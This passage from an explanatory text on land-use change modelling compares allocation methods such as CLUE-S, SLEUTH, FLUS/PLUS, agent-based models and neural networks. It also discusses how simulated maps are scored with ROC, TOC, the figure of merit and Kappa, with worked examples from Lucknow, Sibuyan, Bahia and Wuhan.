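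A "distance to road" variable that mixes village lanes with national highways would therefore average a near-zero effect with a large one. The Indian results may not apply to the Amazon, where a road can open forest that few people could reach before. Most of the Indian villages had long been settled, and their new roads gave residents access to jobs outside farming. AidData's *Is it possible for infrastructure not to hurt forests?* describes a similar finding from Cambodia, where rural roads did not necessarily lead to forest loss.

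### Which drivers the Lucknow model relied on

Phapale and Sharma tested their network's use of each driver by randomly shuffling that driver's values among the cells of the study area and simulating 2020 again. Shuffling keeps the same values but removes their relationship to location. They repeated this five times per driver for each of three trained networks.

Average fall in the figure of merit, from a starting level of 21.0%:

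| Shuffled driver | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Population density | 7.4 |
| Distance to the central business district | 1.9 |
| Distance to major roads | 0.2 |
| Elevation | 0.2 |

Elevation was unlikely to matter because it varies by only about 40 metres across the study area. The result for population was large, about a third of the score, but it ranged from 3.4 to 11.4 points across the three networks.

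The test can't show that population growth drives building in Lucknow, or that roads do not. The population layer comes from a global dataset that spreads census counts over built-up land only and leaves most farmland at zero. Phapale and Sharma then blurred it over a distance of about 500 metres. The layer is therefore partly a blurred map of the existing city, with high values in the centre and lower values extending over the nearest fields. Because most new building went up beside old building, such a map would predict new building well even if population had no effect on it.

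It contains some information of its own, such as which built-up areas are crowded. But lowering its values to simulate slower growth would partly mean giving the network false data about how far the city already extends.

Roads may have scored low for a related reason. The network's window already shows the buildings along the main roads, so it can do without the road layer. Shuffling measures how much a trained model depends on one layer when it has all the others, so an informative variable can score low if other layers supply the same information. Shuffling can also exaggerate a variable's importance. It places dense populations in empty fields, a combination the network never saw in training, and part of the fall in performance may come from the network's poor response to impossible inputs.

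### Drivers that stay fixed and drivers that change

A modeller projecting land use to 2050 can use today's road map throughout or update it as the simulation runs. CLUE-S recalculates its suitability maps every year with new values for drivers that are expected to change, such as population and accessibility. The Lucknow network covers ten years in a single step. It takes its population layer from the start of each decade and keeps the other three drivers fixed, so the 2030 map depends on where people lived in 2020.

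Of the tropical models in the 2014 review that included roads, more than two-thirds kept the road network fixed, although builders were adding almost 17,000 kilometres a year in the Brazilian Amazon alone. A fixed map will miss clearing along roads that don't exist yet, and it will miss more as the projection gets longer. A few models simulated new roads as they ran. Rosa and colleagues found no published tests of those road simulators and doubted that an untested one was better than a fixed map. Other road models had passed tests, but the land-use models did not yet use them. In 2025, Engert and colleagues still described outdated road data as a handicap for deforestation models.

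Updating also treats a correlation as causal. In two of the Sibuyan equations, each extra unit of distance from a road multiplies the odds of the land use by 0.9995. If the unit is a metre, building a road beside a cell that was two kilometres from one would raise the odds 2.7 times. That figure is based on where people farmed relative to old roads, some of which they may have built to reach existing farms. In the Indian villages, the same kind of calculation could have predicted a large effect where there was none.

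A modeller who tests a model on the past can make the opposite mistake and use a road map that is too new. Phapale and Sharma downloaded their roads in November 2026, so the map may include roads built during the decade they were trying to predict. They acknowledge that this could slightly favour their models. The shuffling result suggests that it hardly mattered in Lucknow, but it could matter a great deal in a rainforest model that relies mainly on roads.

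### Scoring a suitability map

A modeller can test a suitability map before simulating any change. The usual method is to rank all the cells by score, select those above a threshold, and count how many of them changed. The Relative Operating Characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for many thresholds, the share of changed cells that are correctly selected against the share of unchanged cells that are wrongly selected.

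The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the result as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen cell that changed ranks above a randomly chosen cell that did not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random. *Recommendations for using the relative operating characteristic (ROC)* (2014) describes the measure as commonly reported and often criticised.

Even when a suitability map has a high AUC, most of the change it predicts can be in the wrong place. Honnef and Pontius predicted where farmers in western Bahia, Brazil, would plant new cropland between 2010 and 2020, using only each cell's distance from the nearest large patch of existing crops. The AUC was 0.84. Of the 74.6 million cells without crops in 2010, 7.75 million gained them. Predicting new crops in every cell within 631 metres of a patch selects about 7.75 million cells, of which 3.1 million are correct and 4.6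 million are wrong.

Six out of ten cells selected at this threshold are wrong, even though the threshold looks good on the ROC curve. It selects 40% of the new cropland and only 7% of the cells that stayed free of crops, but unchanged cells are so numerous that this 7% outnumbers the correctly selected cells.

*The total operating characteristic to measure diagnostic ability for multiple thresholds* (Pontius and Si, 2014) proposed the Total Operating Characteristic (TOC), a curve that plots the number of correctly selected cells against the total number selected. The curve shows how many cells are correct when the model selects as many cells as really changed.

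Honnef and Pontius used published TOC curves to question the conclusions drawn from them. Kamusoko and Gamba had compared three methods for predicting the growth of Harare in 2015 and judged the random forest the best. Its curve is flat at the start, which means that none of its highest-ranked cells became urban. If the random forest had predicted change in only as many cells as actually changed, every one of those predictions would have been wrong. Honnef and Pontius also suspect that several other studies of urban growth included existing urban land in the test. Such land can't become urban again, so a model can improve its score just by identifying it.

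AUC values from different studies are also hard to compare because they often measure different things. The four Sibuyan equations scored between 0.82 and 0.94 for matching the land-use pattern of the time, and it is fairly easy to predict that the forest is on the steep mountains. Engert and colleagues' 0.87 is for forest loss and degradation that had already happened, although their title refers to "future hotspots". The 0.84 from Bahia is for predicting change during a decade after the date of the maps used to produce the ranking, which is much closer to what a projection has to do.

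The Bahia result also provides a baseline for more elaborate models, since it required no data on soil, roads or population. Honnef and Pontius doubt that such drivers would add much, because most of them are correlated with distance to existing crops. They did not test this in Bahia, but they cite a study of the Tehran–Karaj region in Iran by Shafizadeh-Moghadam and colleagues (2021). In that study, a complex model fitted the calibration period better than the simple rule that cities grow next to existing urban land, but it did no better than the rule in the later validation period.

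## Rules that place the change on the map

A modeller needs a rule to turn a demand figure and a suitability map into a new land-use map. The simplest rule converts the most suitable cells first and stops when the converted area meets the demand. Verburg and colleagues object that models of this kind usually handle only one change, such as forest to farmland, because they ignore competition between land uses for the same cell. The methods below handle that competition differently, and each tends to produce a recognisable pattern of growth.

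### CLUE-S: adjusting the scores until the areas fit

For each cell and each land use, CLUE-S adds three numbers:

total score = suitability + resistance + adjustment

Each cell goes to the land use with the highest total of suitability, resistance and an adjustment. Suitability is the probability from the logistic regression. Resistance is a number between 0 and 1, added only for the land use that the cell already has. The adjustment is the same in every cell but differs between land uses.

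The user chooses the resistance. Shifting cultivation gets 0 because farmers abandon each plot after a few years. Verburg and colleagues gave coconut plantations on Sibuyan 0.8 because plantations cost money to establish. Cities get 1, so the program does not convert them unless the demand for built-up land falls. The user can also forbid particular transitions. In the Sibuyan baseline, land without forest could not become forest, so forest could only shrink.

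For each simulated year, the program then works through a loop:

1. It sets aside the cells that may not change, such as those in a nature reserve.
2. It computes the total scores, starting with the same adjustment for every land use, and assigns each cell to the highest.
3. It compares the resulting areas with demand. It raises the adjustment for any land use with too little area and lowers it for any with too much.
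4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the areas match, then saves the map.

An invented example has six cells, four of farmland and two of orchard. Demand for the next year is two cells each of built-up land, farmland and orchard, so two cells must become built-up. Resistance is 0.2 for farmland and 0.6 for orchards, and each adjustment changes by 0.1 per round.

| Cell | Use now | Suitability: built-up | Suitability: farmland | Suitability: orchard | Final score: built-up | Final score: farmland | Final score: orchard | New use |
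|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Built-up |
| 2 | Farmland | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Built-up |
| 3 | Farmland | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Farmland |
| 4 | Farmland | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Farmland |
| 5 | Orchard | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Orchard |
| 6 | Orchard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.20 | Orchard |

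In the first round, all adjustments are zero and no cell changes. Cell 1, for example, scores 0.65 for built-up land but 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 for farmland. Built-up land is two cells short and farmland has two too many, so the program adds 0.1 to every built-up score and subtracts 0.1 from every farmland score. Cell 1 now scores 0.75 for built-up land and 0.70 for farmland, so it becomes built-up. After one more round, cell 2 scores 0.65 for built-up land and 0.60 for farmland, so it also becomes built-up and the areas match demand.

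Cell 5 is the most suitable for building, but it stays an orchard because of its resistance. With no resistance for orchards, the same loop builds on cells 1 and 5 and turns cell 3 from farmland into a replacement orchard. Verburg and colleagues saw this effect on Sibuyan when they cut coconut's resistance from 0.8 to 0. More of the old plantations disappeared and new ones appeared elsewhere, although the total area was the same. The map therefore depends heavily on the resistance values, which users often set by judgement.

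CLUE-S has no random element, so the same inputs always give the same map. It tends to place change where site conditions suit it. In the Sibuyan baseline for 1997 to 2017, coconut spreads in the lowlands, and the belt of grassland above it moves uphill into the forest. The calculation does not require a new built-up cell to touch an existing one, so growth stays close to towns only if the suitability equation includes distance to a town or a similar factor.

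In a second test, around Kuala Lumpur in Malaysia, the model largely missed new urban areas in the centre and south of the region. Verburg and colleagues suspect that poor data on some drivers caused this, and they had no information on population or government planning areas.

They also recommend splitting categories that behave differently. Old-growth forest can only shrink, whereas secondary forest may be cut in one place and regrow in another, so one resistance value can't suit both. Better maps may make such splits easier. *Not All Forests Are Equal* (Neumann and Stanton, 2026) presents a global map from Google that separates six forest and land-use types at 10-metre resolution, with an annual series.

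Users could not inspect the original program's code, which made faults hard to find. *An open and extensible framework for spatially explicit land use change modelling* (Moulds, Buytaert and Mijic, 2015) presents an open version with a second, partly random allocation method. Users can run both methods on the same data to see how much the map depends on the method.

### SLEUTH: growth that starts from existing settlement

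A cellular automaton is a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours, under rules that are the same everywhere. In land-use models, the rules usually also include drivers and a random draw. During the simulation, new building makes further building nearby more likely.

SLEUTH is a long-established cellular automaton for urban growth. Its name lists its input maps: slope, land use, exclusion (where nobody may build), urban extent, transportation and hillshade, a relief image used only as a backdrop. In each simulated year it applies four growth rules:

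1. Spontaneous growth: the program picks cells at random anywhere on the map and builds on them if the slope allows.
2. New spreading centres: some of these isolated cells gain built-up neighbours and become the core of a new settlement.
3. Edge growth: an open cell with at least three built-up neighbours may become built-up.
4. Road-influenced growth: starting from some of the new cells, the program looks for a road nearby, moves a random distance along it and starts a settlement there.

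Five coefficients, each from 0 to 100, control these rules. Diffusion sets how much scattered building occurs, breed sets how readily isolated cells become new centres, and spread sets how fast edges advance. Slope resistance limits building on steep land, and road gravity sets how strongly roads attract it.

Modellers search for the values of SLEUTH's five coefficients. Each coefficient has 101 possible values, which gives about 10.5 billion combinations, too many to try. A typical search begins with five widely spaced values for each, or 3,125 combinations, and then tries smaller steps around the best ones. Modellers start each trial from the oldest urban map and compare the simulated growth with later maps, so they need urban maps for at least four dates.

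The best combination depends on how the modeller measures the match, and users can choose from more than a dozen statistics. In 2007, Dietzel and Clarke proposed a single measure, the Optimal SLEUTH Metric (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Urban growth simulation in different scenarios using the SLEUTH model*). Even a good match may not identify how the city grew. If scattered houses gradually merged into a suburb, either a high diffusion value or a high spread value might reproduce the later maps fairly well, but the two would produce different patterns on land that is still empty.

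Because the rules involve chance, modellers run SLEUTH many times and count how often each cell becomes built-up. Every run uses the same coefficients and input maps, so the count doesn't account for possible errors in them. A cell that becomes built-up in 60 of 100 runs therefore isn't necessarily 60% likely to be built on in reality.

SLEUTH can place new settlements away from the city, often beside roads. *The Impact of Data Time Span on Forecast Accuracy* used it to simulate growth around Pisa, Italy, to 2027. Over 100 runs, new detached settlements formed towards and along existing roads.

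SLEUTH users do not enter a demand figure. Pontius, Castella and colleagues (2018) compared nine models in *Lessons and challenges in land change modeling* and found that users could set the final area of each category in seven of them, but not in SLEUTH. The amount of growth depends on SLEUTH's coefficients and the available land, so a planner can change it only indirectly, as with the Lucknow network.

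### FLUS and PLUS: a weighted draw for each cell

FLUS, which a Chinese team published in 2017, combines a cellular automaton with a demand figure. For each cell, it multiplies the suitability for a land use by the share of nearby cells that already have that use. It also multiplies the score of the cell's present use by an inertia coefficient and can reduce the scores of difficult conversions. Inertia resembles resistance in CLUE-S, but FLUS changes it during the run. If farmland is falling further below demand, for instance, its inertia rises and more fields stay farmland.

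FLUS then selects each cell's land use by a weighted random draw, known as roulette selection. Suppose a field at the edge of a city scores 0.30 for farmland, 0.15 for built-up land and 0.05 for forest. These scores add up to 0.50, so the field has a 60% chance of staying farmland, a 30% chance of becoming built-up and a 10% chance of becoming forest. CLUE-S would always assign the field to farmland. If inertia raised the farmland score to 0.36, the chance of staying farmland in FLUS would rise only to 64%.

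PLUS, the model that Liang and colleagues tested in Wuhan, keeps the roulette and computes the score as

score = P × Ω × D

P is the growth probability from the random forest. Ω is the share of neighbouring cells that already have the land use, which the user can multiply by a weight. D is a coefficient that adjusts the total number of cells with that land use towards demand. If a shortage grows from 100 to 120 cells between two rounds, D is multiplied by 1.2. If an excess grows from 100 to 125 cells, D is multiplied by 0.8. If the gap shrinks, D stays the same.

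In Wuhan, the neighbourhood was the eight surrounding cells. If three of the cells around a field are built-up, Ω is 0.375. With P = 0.4 for built-up land and D = 1, the field's score is then 0.15. If none are built-up, Ω and the score are both 0, however good the site is, so a model that only multiplied these numbers could never start a new settlement.

PLUS avoids this problem by using random seeds. When a cell has no neighbours of the right kind, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below P, the program multiplies it by a setting, which Liang and colleagues put at 0.1, and uses the result in place of Ω. For the isolated field, a draw of 0.3 gives a score of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012. That is less than a tenth of the score of the field at the city's edge, but enough for a new patch to appear occasionally and then grow.

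When the roulette draw selects a new use for a cell, the cell changes only if a table of permitted transitions allows it and P exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies randomly around a central value that starts at 1. In Wuhan, this central value fell by 10% whenever progress towards demand slowed. The best sites therefore tend to change early, and poorer ones follow if demand still isn't met.

Liang and colleagues simulated land-use change in Wuhan from 2003 to 2013 with PLUS, two reduced versions of PLUS, and FLUS. The figure of merit ranges from 0 to 1. A patch is a group of touching cells with the same land use.

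| Model | Figure of merit | Patches on the 2013 map |
|---|---|---|
| PLUS | 0.264 | 71,063 |
| PLUS without seeds | 0.251 | 65,606 |
| PLUS with the older way of deriving rules | 0.131 | 52,320 |
| FLUS | 0.190 | 46,804 |
| Observed map | | 77,890 |

CLUE-S and FLUS derive their rules the older way, from the pattern on a single map instead of from the cells that changed between two maps. Switching PLUS to the older method halved its score, putting it below FLUS, while removing the seeds lowered the score by only about one point in a hundred. Most of PLUS's advantage over FLUS therefore seems to come from the suitability map and little from the seeds.

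The comparison also gives the newer rules an advantage, because Liang and colleagues derived them from changes in 2003–2013 and then scored the models on the same decade. The single-map method used no direct information about what changed in those years.

The seeds matter more for the look of the map. They raise the number of patches toward the observed figure, which matters to ecologists studying fragmented habitat. But the user chooses the strength of the seeds, and Liang and colleagues set all their parameters by trial and error. The number of new settlements on a PLUS map partly depends on that setting, so it isn't independent evidence that a city will spread out.

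### Simulated landholders

The agents in an agent-based model represent the people who decide what happens to land, such as households, farmers or land managers. Typically, each agent reviews its options every year and rules out any that are illegal or that it can't afford. It then chooses by expected profit, by a rule of thumb or by copying neighbours. The program updates the map, and perhaps prices, before the next year begins.

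Two fields with the same soil, slope and distance to a road can end up with different uses because of who owns them. A hypothetical farmer earns 100,000 rupees a year from a field, discounts future income at 5% a year, and has an offer of 1.5 million rupees from a developer. If the family expects to farm the field indefinitely, that income is worth 2 million rupees today, and the farmer refuses. If the farmer will retire in ten years with no successor and counts only the income until then, it is worth about 772,000 rupees, and the farmer sells.

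Such a model can test policies that change landholders' decisions. Suppose the government pays the retiring farmer an extra 100,000 rupees a year to keep the field in use. Ten years' income is then worth about 1.54 million rupees, slightly more than the offer, so the field remains a farm. The National Research Council points out that a model based purely on past patterns may be able to test only policies that change its input maps, and a payment to landholders doesn't appear on those maps.

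Finding out how people decide is difficult. A modeller may need surveys of farmers' incomes, plans and attitudes, and must then assume that the answers will hold in future. The National Research Council also warns that a model built from general processes, without data on the particular place, may reproduce observed patterns poorly. Different decision rules can produce the same map, so a map that matches the observed pattern doesn't prove that the rules are right.

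These demands help explain why most agent-based models cover small areas. *An agent-based approach to model land-use change at a regional scale* (Verburg, Valbuena and colleagues, 2010) describes regional applications as limited and proposes a framework for them.

In an agent-based model, the agents' decisions determine both the total amount of change and its pattern. Change tends to follow the boundaries of the agents' holdings. Agents who copy one another will produce clusters, and agents who differ greatly in age or wealth will produce a patchwork. SAMBA, the only agent-based model in the comparison by Pontius and colleagues, was one of two models in which users could not set the final areas.

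### Neural networks that produce the whole map

A convolutional network learns its neighbourhood rules from past maps. It passes small filters over a map and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the cells under the filter, using weights set during training. One filter might detect the edge of a town, and another a line of houses along a road.

In the Lucknow network of Phapale and Sharma, the program encodes the category of each cell in the 32-by-32 window as 16 numbers and adds the four drivers, which makes 20 layers. Successive filters shrink the window to 16, 8 and then 4 cells on a side, so each position summarises a wider area. Further filters expand it back to 32 by 32 and restore fine detail from the earlier steps. The network then gives the probability that each cell will be in each category ten years later.

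To cover the whole city, the program moves the window 16 cells at a time and blends the overlapping predictions. It then assigns each cell its most probable category, with no random draw.

Choosing the most probable category for each cell helps to explain why the network projects almost no new building away from the existing city. Suppose 100 isolated fields each have a 5% chance of becoming built-up. About five will do so, but the map shows no new building because farmland is the most probable category for every field. A roulette draw would mark about five fields as built-up, which gives a realistic scatter, but each pick would have only a 5% chance of being right. Choosing the most probable category therefore gets more individual cells right but misses the scattered pattern of new building.

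The test on 2010–2020 fits this account. More than 98% of the new built-up cells that the models placed correctly lay within 200 metres of existing built-up land. Of the new built-up cells they missed, 18% to 29% lay farther away. Both the network and the random forest also filled in open land between built-up patches.

Google has applied deep learning to much larger areas. *Forecasting the future of forests with AI* (Purves and Stanton, 2025) describes ForestCast, which predicts where people will clear forest. It uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into pieces and learns how they relate. The network takes in a whole tile of pixels and returns a risk for every pixel at once. Its inputs are satellite images and a "change history", which records which pixels have already lost their forest and in what year.

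*ForestCast* tested ways to predict forest loss in Southeast Asia. The team expected images to help, but the change history alone gave equally accurate predictions. That history already shows how much forest each tile has lost, whether the loss is speeding up, and which way the clearing is moving. The best models also did as well without slope and distance to roads, and the deep-learning models beat a random forest.

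This agrees with the Bahia result in the previous section, where distance to existing crops ranked cells fairly well with no other data. It also means that ForestCast tends to predict clearing that continues from recent clearing. A new frontier in untouched forest leaves little trace in the change history beforehand.

Purves and Stanton report that ForestCast matches or exceeds methods that use specialised inputs such as road maps. This result only compares models with each other, and all of them could still miss most of the clearing. *Can Deep Learning help to forecast deforestation in the Amazonian Rainforest?* (2023) found only low predictability one year ahead at a resolution of 30 metres. The two studies use different regions and data, so their results don't contradict each other, but predicting the exact pixel is clearly much harder than predicting the general area.

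People who protect forests can already use other forecasts. *ForestForesight_predictions*, from WWF-NL, the Dutch branch of WWF, maps places where the predicted probability of clearing in the next six months is at least 0.5. *Forecasting the risks of deforestation* (2025), from the French agricultural research centre CIRAD, introduces Deforisk, a free tool that tropical countries can use to make their own risk maps. These maps help people decide where to send rangers or money, but they don't show how land would change under different policies.

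### Protected zones, new roads and forbidden transitions

Scenarios can differ in how much land changes and in where change may happen. The scenarios in Liang and colleagues' projections of Wuhan for 2035 differ almost entirely in amount. The "ecological protection" scenario has 112,584 hectares of urban land and the trend scenario has 140,758, but both use the same suitability map and allocation settings. The protection scenario keeps more forest because its forest total is set higher, and the allocation rules determine which forest remains. No forest is off limits in that scenario.

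A modeller can protect particular places by adding a map of cells that may not change. CLUE-S skips those cells, and SLEUTH uses an exclusion map for the same purpose. *UrbanVCA* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), whose cellular automaton uses real land parcels instead of square cells, multiplies the score by 0 where nobody may build.

The same reserve can have different effects depending on how the model treats the total amount of change. If cell 1 in the six-cell example becomes a reserve, CLUE-S needs one more round and places the same amount of building on cells 2 and 3 instead. When Verburg and colleagues modelled protection of the forest in the west of Sibuyan, clearing likewise moved to the island's eastern and southern slopes and to the edges of the protected area.

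In SLEUTH, an attempt to build on an excluded cell fails, and no rule moves that building elsewhere, so the reserve tends to reduce total growth. Protection thus displaces all the change it blocks in CLUE-S, but prevents much of it in SLEUTH. The real effect is probably somewhere between the two and depends on why people wanted the land. A modeller using CLUE-S could also lower the demand figure, but would need evidence for how much.

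Yao and colleagues did recalculate the total when they simulated Shunde, an industrial district in southern China, to 2030. One of their scenarios bans building on farmland, and another also bans it inside the official ecological protection zone. They report that the stricter scenario cuts the loss of farmland and ecological land by at least 60%. But about 91% of the land that became construction land between 2012 and 2018 had been farmland, so a model that forbids this conversion will almost inevitably show a large saving. The simulation assumes the ban is perfectly enforced, so its result is not evidence that a real ban would work.

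In SLEUTH, users add a new road to the transportation map, and settlements can then form along it. In CLUE-S, a new road changes nearby cells' distance to a road and therefore their suitability. A new highway would probably hardly change the Lucknow network's forecast, because the network makes so little use of its road layer. In the version of ForestCast that uses only past clearing, a newly approved highway or newly created reserve would not change the forecast until the pattern of clearing changed.

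Many policies are weaker than a ban. Lucknow's development authority, for example, would presumably approve many of the building plans in the area it may take over. An exclusion map would stop all building there and so overstate the policy. A modeller could instead reduce the built-up scores there by, say, 30%, though that figure would need evidence, just as the factors applied to transition rates do. Because the Lucknow network has no input for planning permission, the modeller would have to apply the reduction to its output.

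## Measuring how well a simulated map matches an observed one

The obvious way to score a simulated map is to count the cells that match the observed map for the same date, but a map that predicts no change can also score well when little land changes. In Lucknow, only 8.08% of the study area changed category between 2010 and 2020, so an unaltered copy of the 2010 map matches the observed 2020 map on 91.92% of the area. The best of Phapale and Sharma's simulations of 2020 matches it on 91.85%.

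Modellers call an unchanged copy of the earlier map the null model, because it predicts that nothing changes. None of the Lucknow models agreed with the 2020 map more often than the null model did. But the null model can't show a planner where the city will grow, because it contains no new buildings. Percentage agreement mainly measures how much land stayed the same, so modellers need a separate measure of how well a model predicted the change.

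### Comparing three maps

Two maps of 2020 can't show which cells changed. For that, the modeller also needs the map from the start of the period. Comparing the starting map, the observed final map and the simulated final map sorts every cell into one of five outcomes:

- Hit: the cell changed, and the model simulated the right change.
- Miss: the cell changed, but the model left it as it was.
- Wrong hit: the cell changed, but the model changed it to the wrong category, for example to woodland when it became built-up.
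- False alarm: the cell stayed the same, but the model changed it.
- Correct rejection: the cell stayed the same, and so did the simulated cell.

The figure of merit leaves out the correct rejections:

figure of merit = hits / (hits + misses + wrong hits + false alarms)

It is 100% if the simulated change matches the observed change exactly, and 0% if the model gets no change right.

The main Lucknow model is a neural network with "attention gates", components meant to help it focus on the relevant parts of a map. In the version trained with extra weight on rare categories, hits cover 2.66% of the study area, misses 5.22%, wrong hits 0.20% and false alarms 4.61%. The figure of merit is therefore 2.66 / 12.69, or 21.0%. The network placed about 33 square kilometres of change correctly, missed 64 and simulated 56 where nothing had changed.

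Scores for Lucknow in 2020, from Phapale and Sharma. All columns except the figure of merit are percentages of the study area:

| Model | Agreement | Hits | Misses | Wrong hits | False alarms | Figure of merit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 91.92 | 0.00 | 8.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 85.20 | 3.77 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 10.50 | 20.3 |
| Plain network, unweighted | 91.71 | 2.17 | 5.71 | 0.20 | 2.38 | 20.8 |
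| Plain network, weighted | 89.51 | 2.96 | 4.88 | 0.24 | 5.37 | 22.0 |
| Attention network, unweighted | 91.85 | 1.95 | 5.95 | 0.19 | 2.02 | 19.3 |
| Attention network, weighted | 89.98 | 2.66 | 5.22 | 0.20 | 4.61 | 21.0 |

The plain network had a higher figure of merit than the network with attention gates, both with and without weighting. The random forest had the most hits, but it simulated change on 14.6% of the area, and only about a quarter of that change was correct, compared with almost half for the unweighted networks.

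Errors in the observed maps also affect these scores. The models almost never remove built-up land, so they miss nearly all of the about 4,100 doubtful cells that stop being built-up in those maps. Leaving those cells out would raise the weighted attention network's figure of merit from 21.0% to about 22.5%, an increase larger than the gap between that network and the best model.

### What a figure of merit of 21% means

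The figure of merit relates algebraically to the null model and to guesswork. Let H, M, W and F be the shares of the area that are hits, misses, wrong hits and false alarms, and let C be the share that is correct rejections.

The model is right on H + C. The null model is right wherever nothing changed, which is F + C. The model therefore agrees with the observed map more often than the null model only if

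H > F

To beat the null model, a model needs more hits than false alarms. Misses and wrong hits make no difference, because the null model is wrong on those cells too. In Lucknow, the weighted attention network has 2.66% hits and 4.61% false alarms, so it should trail the null model by 1.95 percentage points. The table shows a gap of 1.94 because of rounding.

Now suppose that only one transition is possible, such as forest to farmland, and that the model simulates the right total amount of change. Wrong hits can't occur, and every missed cell has a matching false alarm somewhere else, so M = F. The figure of merit becomes

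H / (H + 2F)

Under these conditions, the figure of merit is exactly one third when hits equal false alarms, so a model needs a higher figure to beat the null model.

The rule fails when a model simulates too little change. A model that correctly changes just one cell in Lucknow beats the null model, even though its figure of merit is almost zero. The unweighted attention network simulates about half of the observed change, so it comes close to beating the null model with a figure of merit of only 19.3%.

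Random guessing scores above zero. Suppose that a share p of the land changes and the model scatters the same amount of change at random. A cell then has a chance p of changing in reality and, independently, a chance p of changing in the simulation. Hits cover p × p of the area, while misses and false alarms each cover p × (1 − p), so the figure of merit is

p² / (p² + 2p(1 − p)) = p / (2 − p)

For Lucknow, p is 0.0808 and the result is 4.2%. With four categories, a random map would score slightly lower, because some of its changes would be to the wrong category. The best Lucknow score, 22.0%, is about five times what chance would give, but the same model matches the 2020 map less often than the null model does. Most of the cells the models change are wrong.

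*Criteria to Confirm Models that Simulate Deforestation and Carbon Disturbance* (Pontius, 2018) points out that very different maps can have the same figure of merit. If people clear 20% of a forest, a model that predicts clearing on only 4% of it, all in the right places, scores 4/20, or 20%. A model that predicts the loss of the whole forest also scores 20%, because 20% of the forest is hits and 80% is false alarms. In Lucknow, a map with buildings on every remaining field, wood and pond would score 6.8%, which is better than a map that places the right amount of building at random.

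This tolerance of excess change follows from the formula. Its denominator is the observed change plus the false alarms. Simulating change in one more cell turns a miss into a hit if the change is right, and adds a false alarm if it is wrong. The figure of merit rises on average if

q / (1 − q) > figure of merit

where q is the chance that the extra change is right. At a score of 19.3%, q only has to exceed 16%. For percentage agreement to rise, q would have to exceed 50%.

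That explains how weighting affected the attention network. The weighted version simulated change on an additional 3.31% of the area and gained hits on 0.71% of the area, so about 21% of the additional change was correct. Its figure of merit rose by 1.7 points and its agreement fell by 1.9 points. Neither change is enough to determine which version is more useful. Phapale and Sharma also found that the usual way of choosing between such networks, by their average accuracy over all cells, would have selected the version with the lowest figure of merit.

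Two simpler ratios are often easier to use. The first is hits divided by all simulated change, which gives the share of predicted changes that were correct. It was 36% for the weighted attention network. The second is the share of observed change to a single category that the model predicted correctly. For built-up land, this was 48% for the same network and 65% for the random forest, but the random forest predicted 2.3 times as many new built-up cells as were observed.

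### The dispute over Kappa

Many published land-use models come with a different score, Cohen's Kappa, which adjusts percentage agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

Kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. To find p<sub>e</sub>, the modeller multiplies each category's share of one map by its share of the other and adds the products. A Kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

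Persistence also inflates Kappa. For Lucknow's null model, which predicts no change at all, p<sub>o</sub> is 0.919 and the category areas give a p<sub>e</sub> of 0.584, so Kappa is about 0.81. On the most widely used scale for interpreting Kappa, that is on the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement. The score is high because Kappa compares the simulated map with one whose categories are scattered at random over the whole area, and any map that starts from the real city of 2010 will easily do better than that.

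Specialists in satellite mapping adopted Kappa in the early 1980s to measure the accuracy of land-cover maps. They wanted a better measure than percentage agreement, which can be very high for a map that leaves out a rare category altogether. Supporters also argued that Kappa works for single categories as well as whole maps, that statisticians can test whether two Kappa values differ, and that published scales make it easy to interpret.

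In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, Foody rejects all of these arguments for Kappa, noting that simpler measures also work for single categories and allow statistical tests, and that the scales for interpreting Kappa are arbitrary. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each category is. Foody shows this with two invented maps of 1,000 cells, each 95% correct. One has two categories of nearly equal size and a Kappa of 0.900. In the other, one category covers only 25 cells, the map misclassifies all of them, and Kappa is −0.026.

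Kappa is arguably a fair measure of the second map, which is useless for finding the rare category. It is harder to defend for Foody's third example, which is about 95% correct both overall and for each category separately, but has a Kappa of only 0.592, or "moderate" on the same scale.

Foody's main objection to Kappa is that chance agreement doesn't matter, because a label on a map is either right or wrong and a user has no reason to mark down one that is right by luck. This is convincing for a map of present land cover, but less so for a simulation. People who use a land change model to look ahead want to know whether it has any skill, which they can judge only by comparing it with something simpler. Foody also treats skill as separate from accuracy. The main problem with using Kappa for land change models is therefore that its baseline is far too easy to beat, rather than that it has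 one.

Kappa Simulation, which other researchers proposed in 2011, keeps the formula and changes the baseline. It starts from the real initial map and asks how often the simulated and observed maps would agree if each model's changes fell at random within each starting category. The expected agreement is

p<sub>e</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> Q<sub>ij</sub>

where s<sub>i</sub> is the share of the area that starts in category i, P<sub>ij</sub> is the observed transition rate from i to j, and Q<sub>ij</sub> is the simulated rate. For the null model, expected and observed agreement are the same, so it always scores 0.

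The next table applies both measures to Lucknow, with the map reduced to two categories, built-up and not built-up. The scores are calculated from Phapale and Sharma's cell counts.

| Model | Agreement | Kappa | Kappa Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 93.7% | 0.83 | 0 |
| Attention network, weighted | 91.9% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 88.4% | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The null model ranks first on Kappa and last on Kappa Simulation. Kappa Simulation's baseline accounts for persistence, but the score still combines errors in the amount of change with errors in its location. The network and the random forest have almost the same Kappa Simulation score, although one simulated 1.3 times the observed amount of new building and the other 2.3 times.

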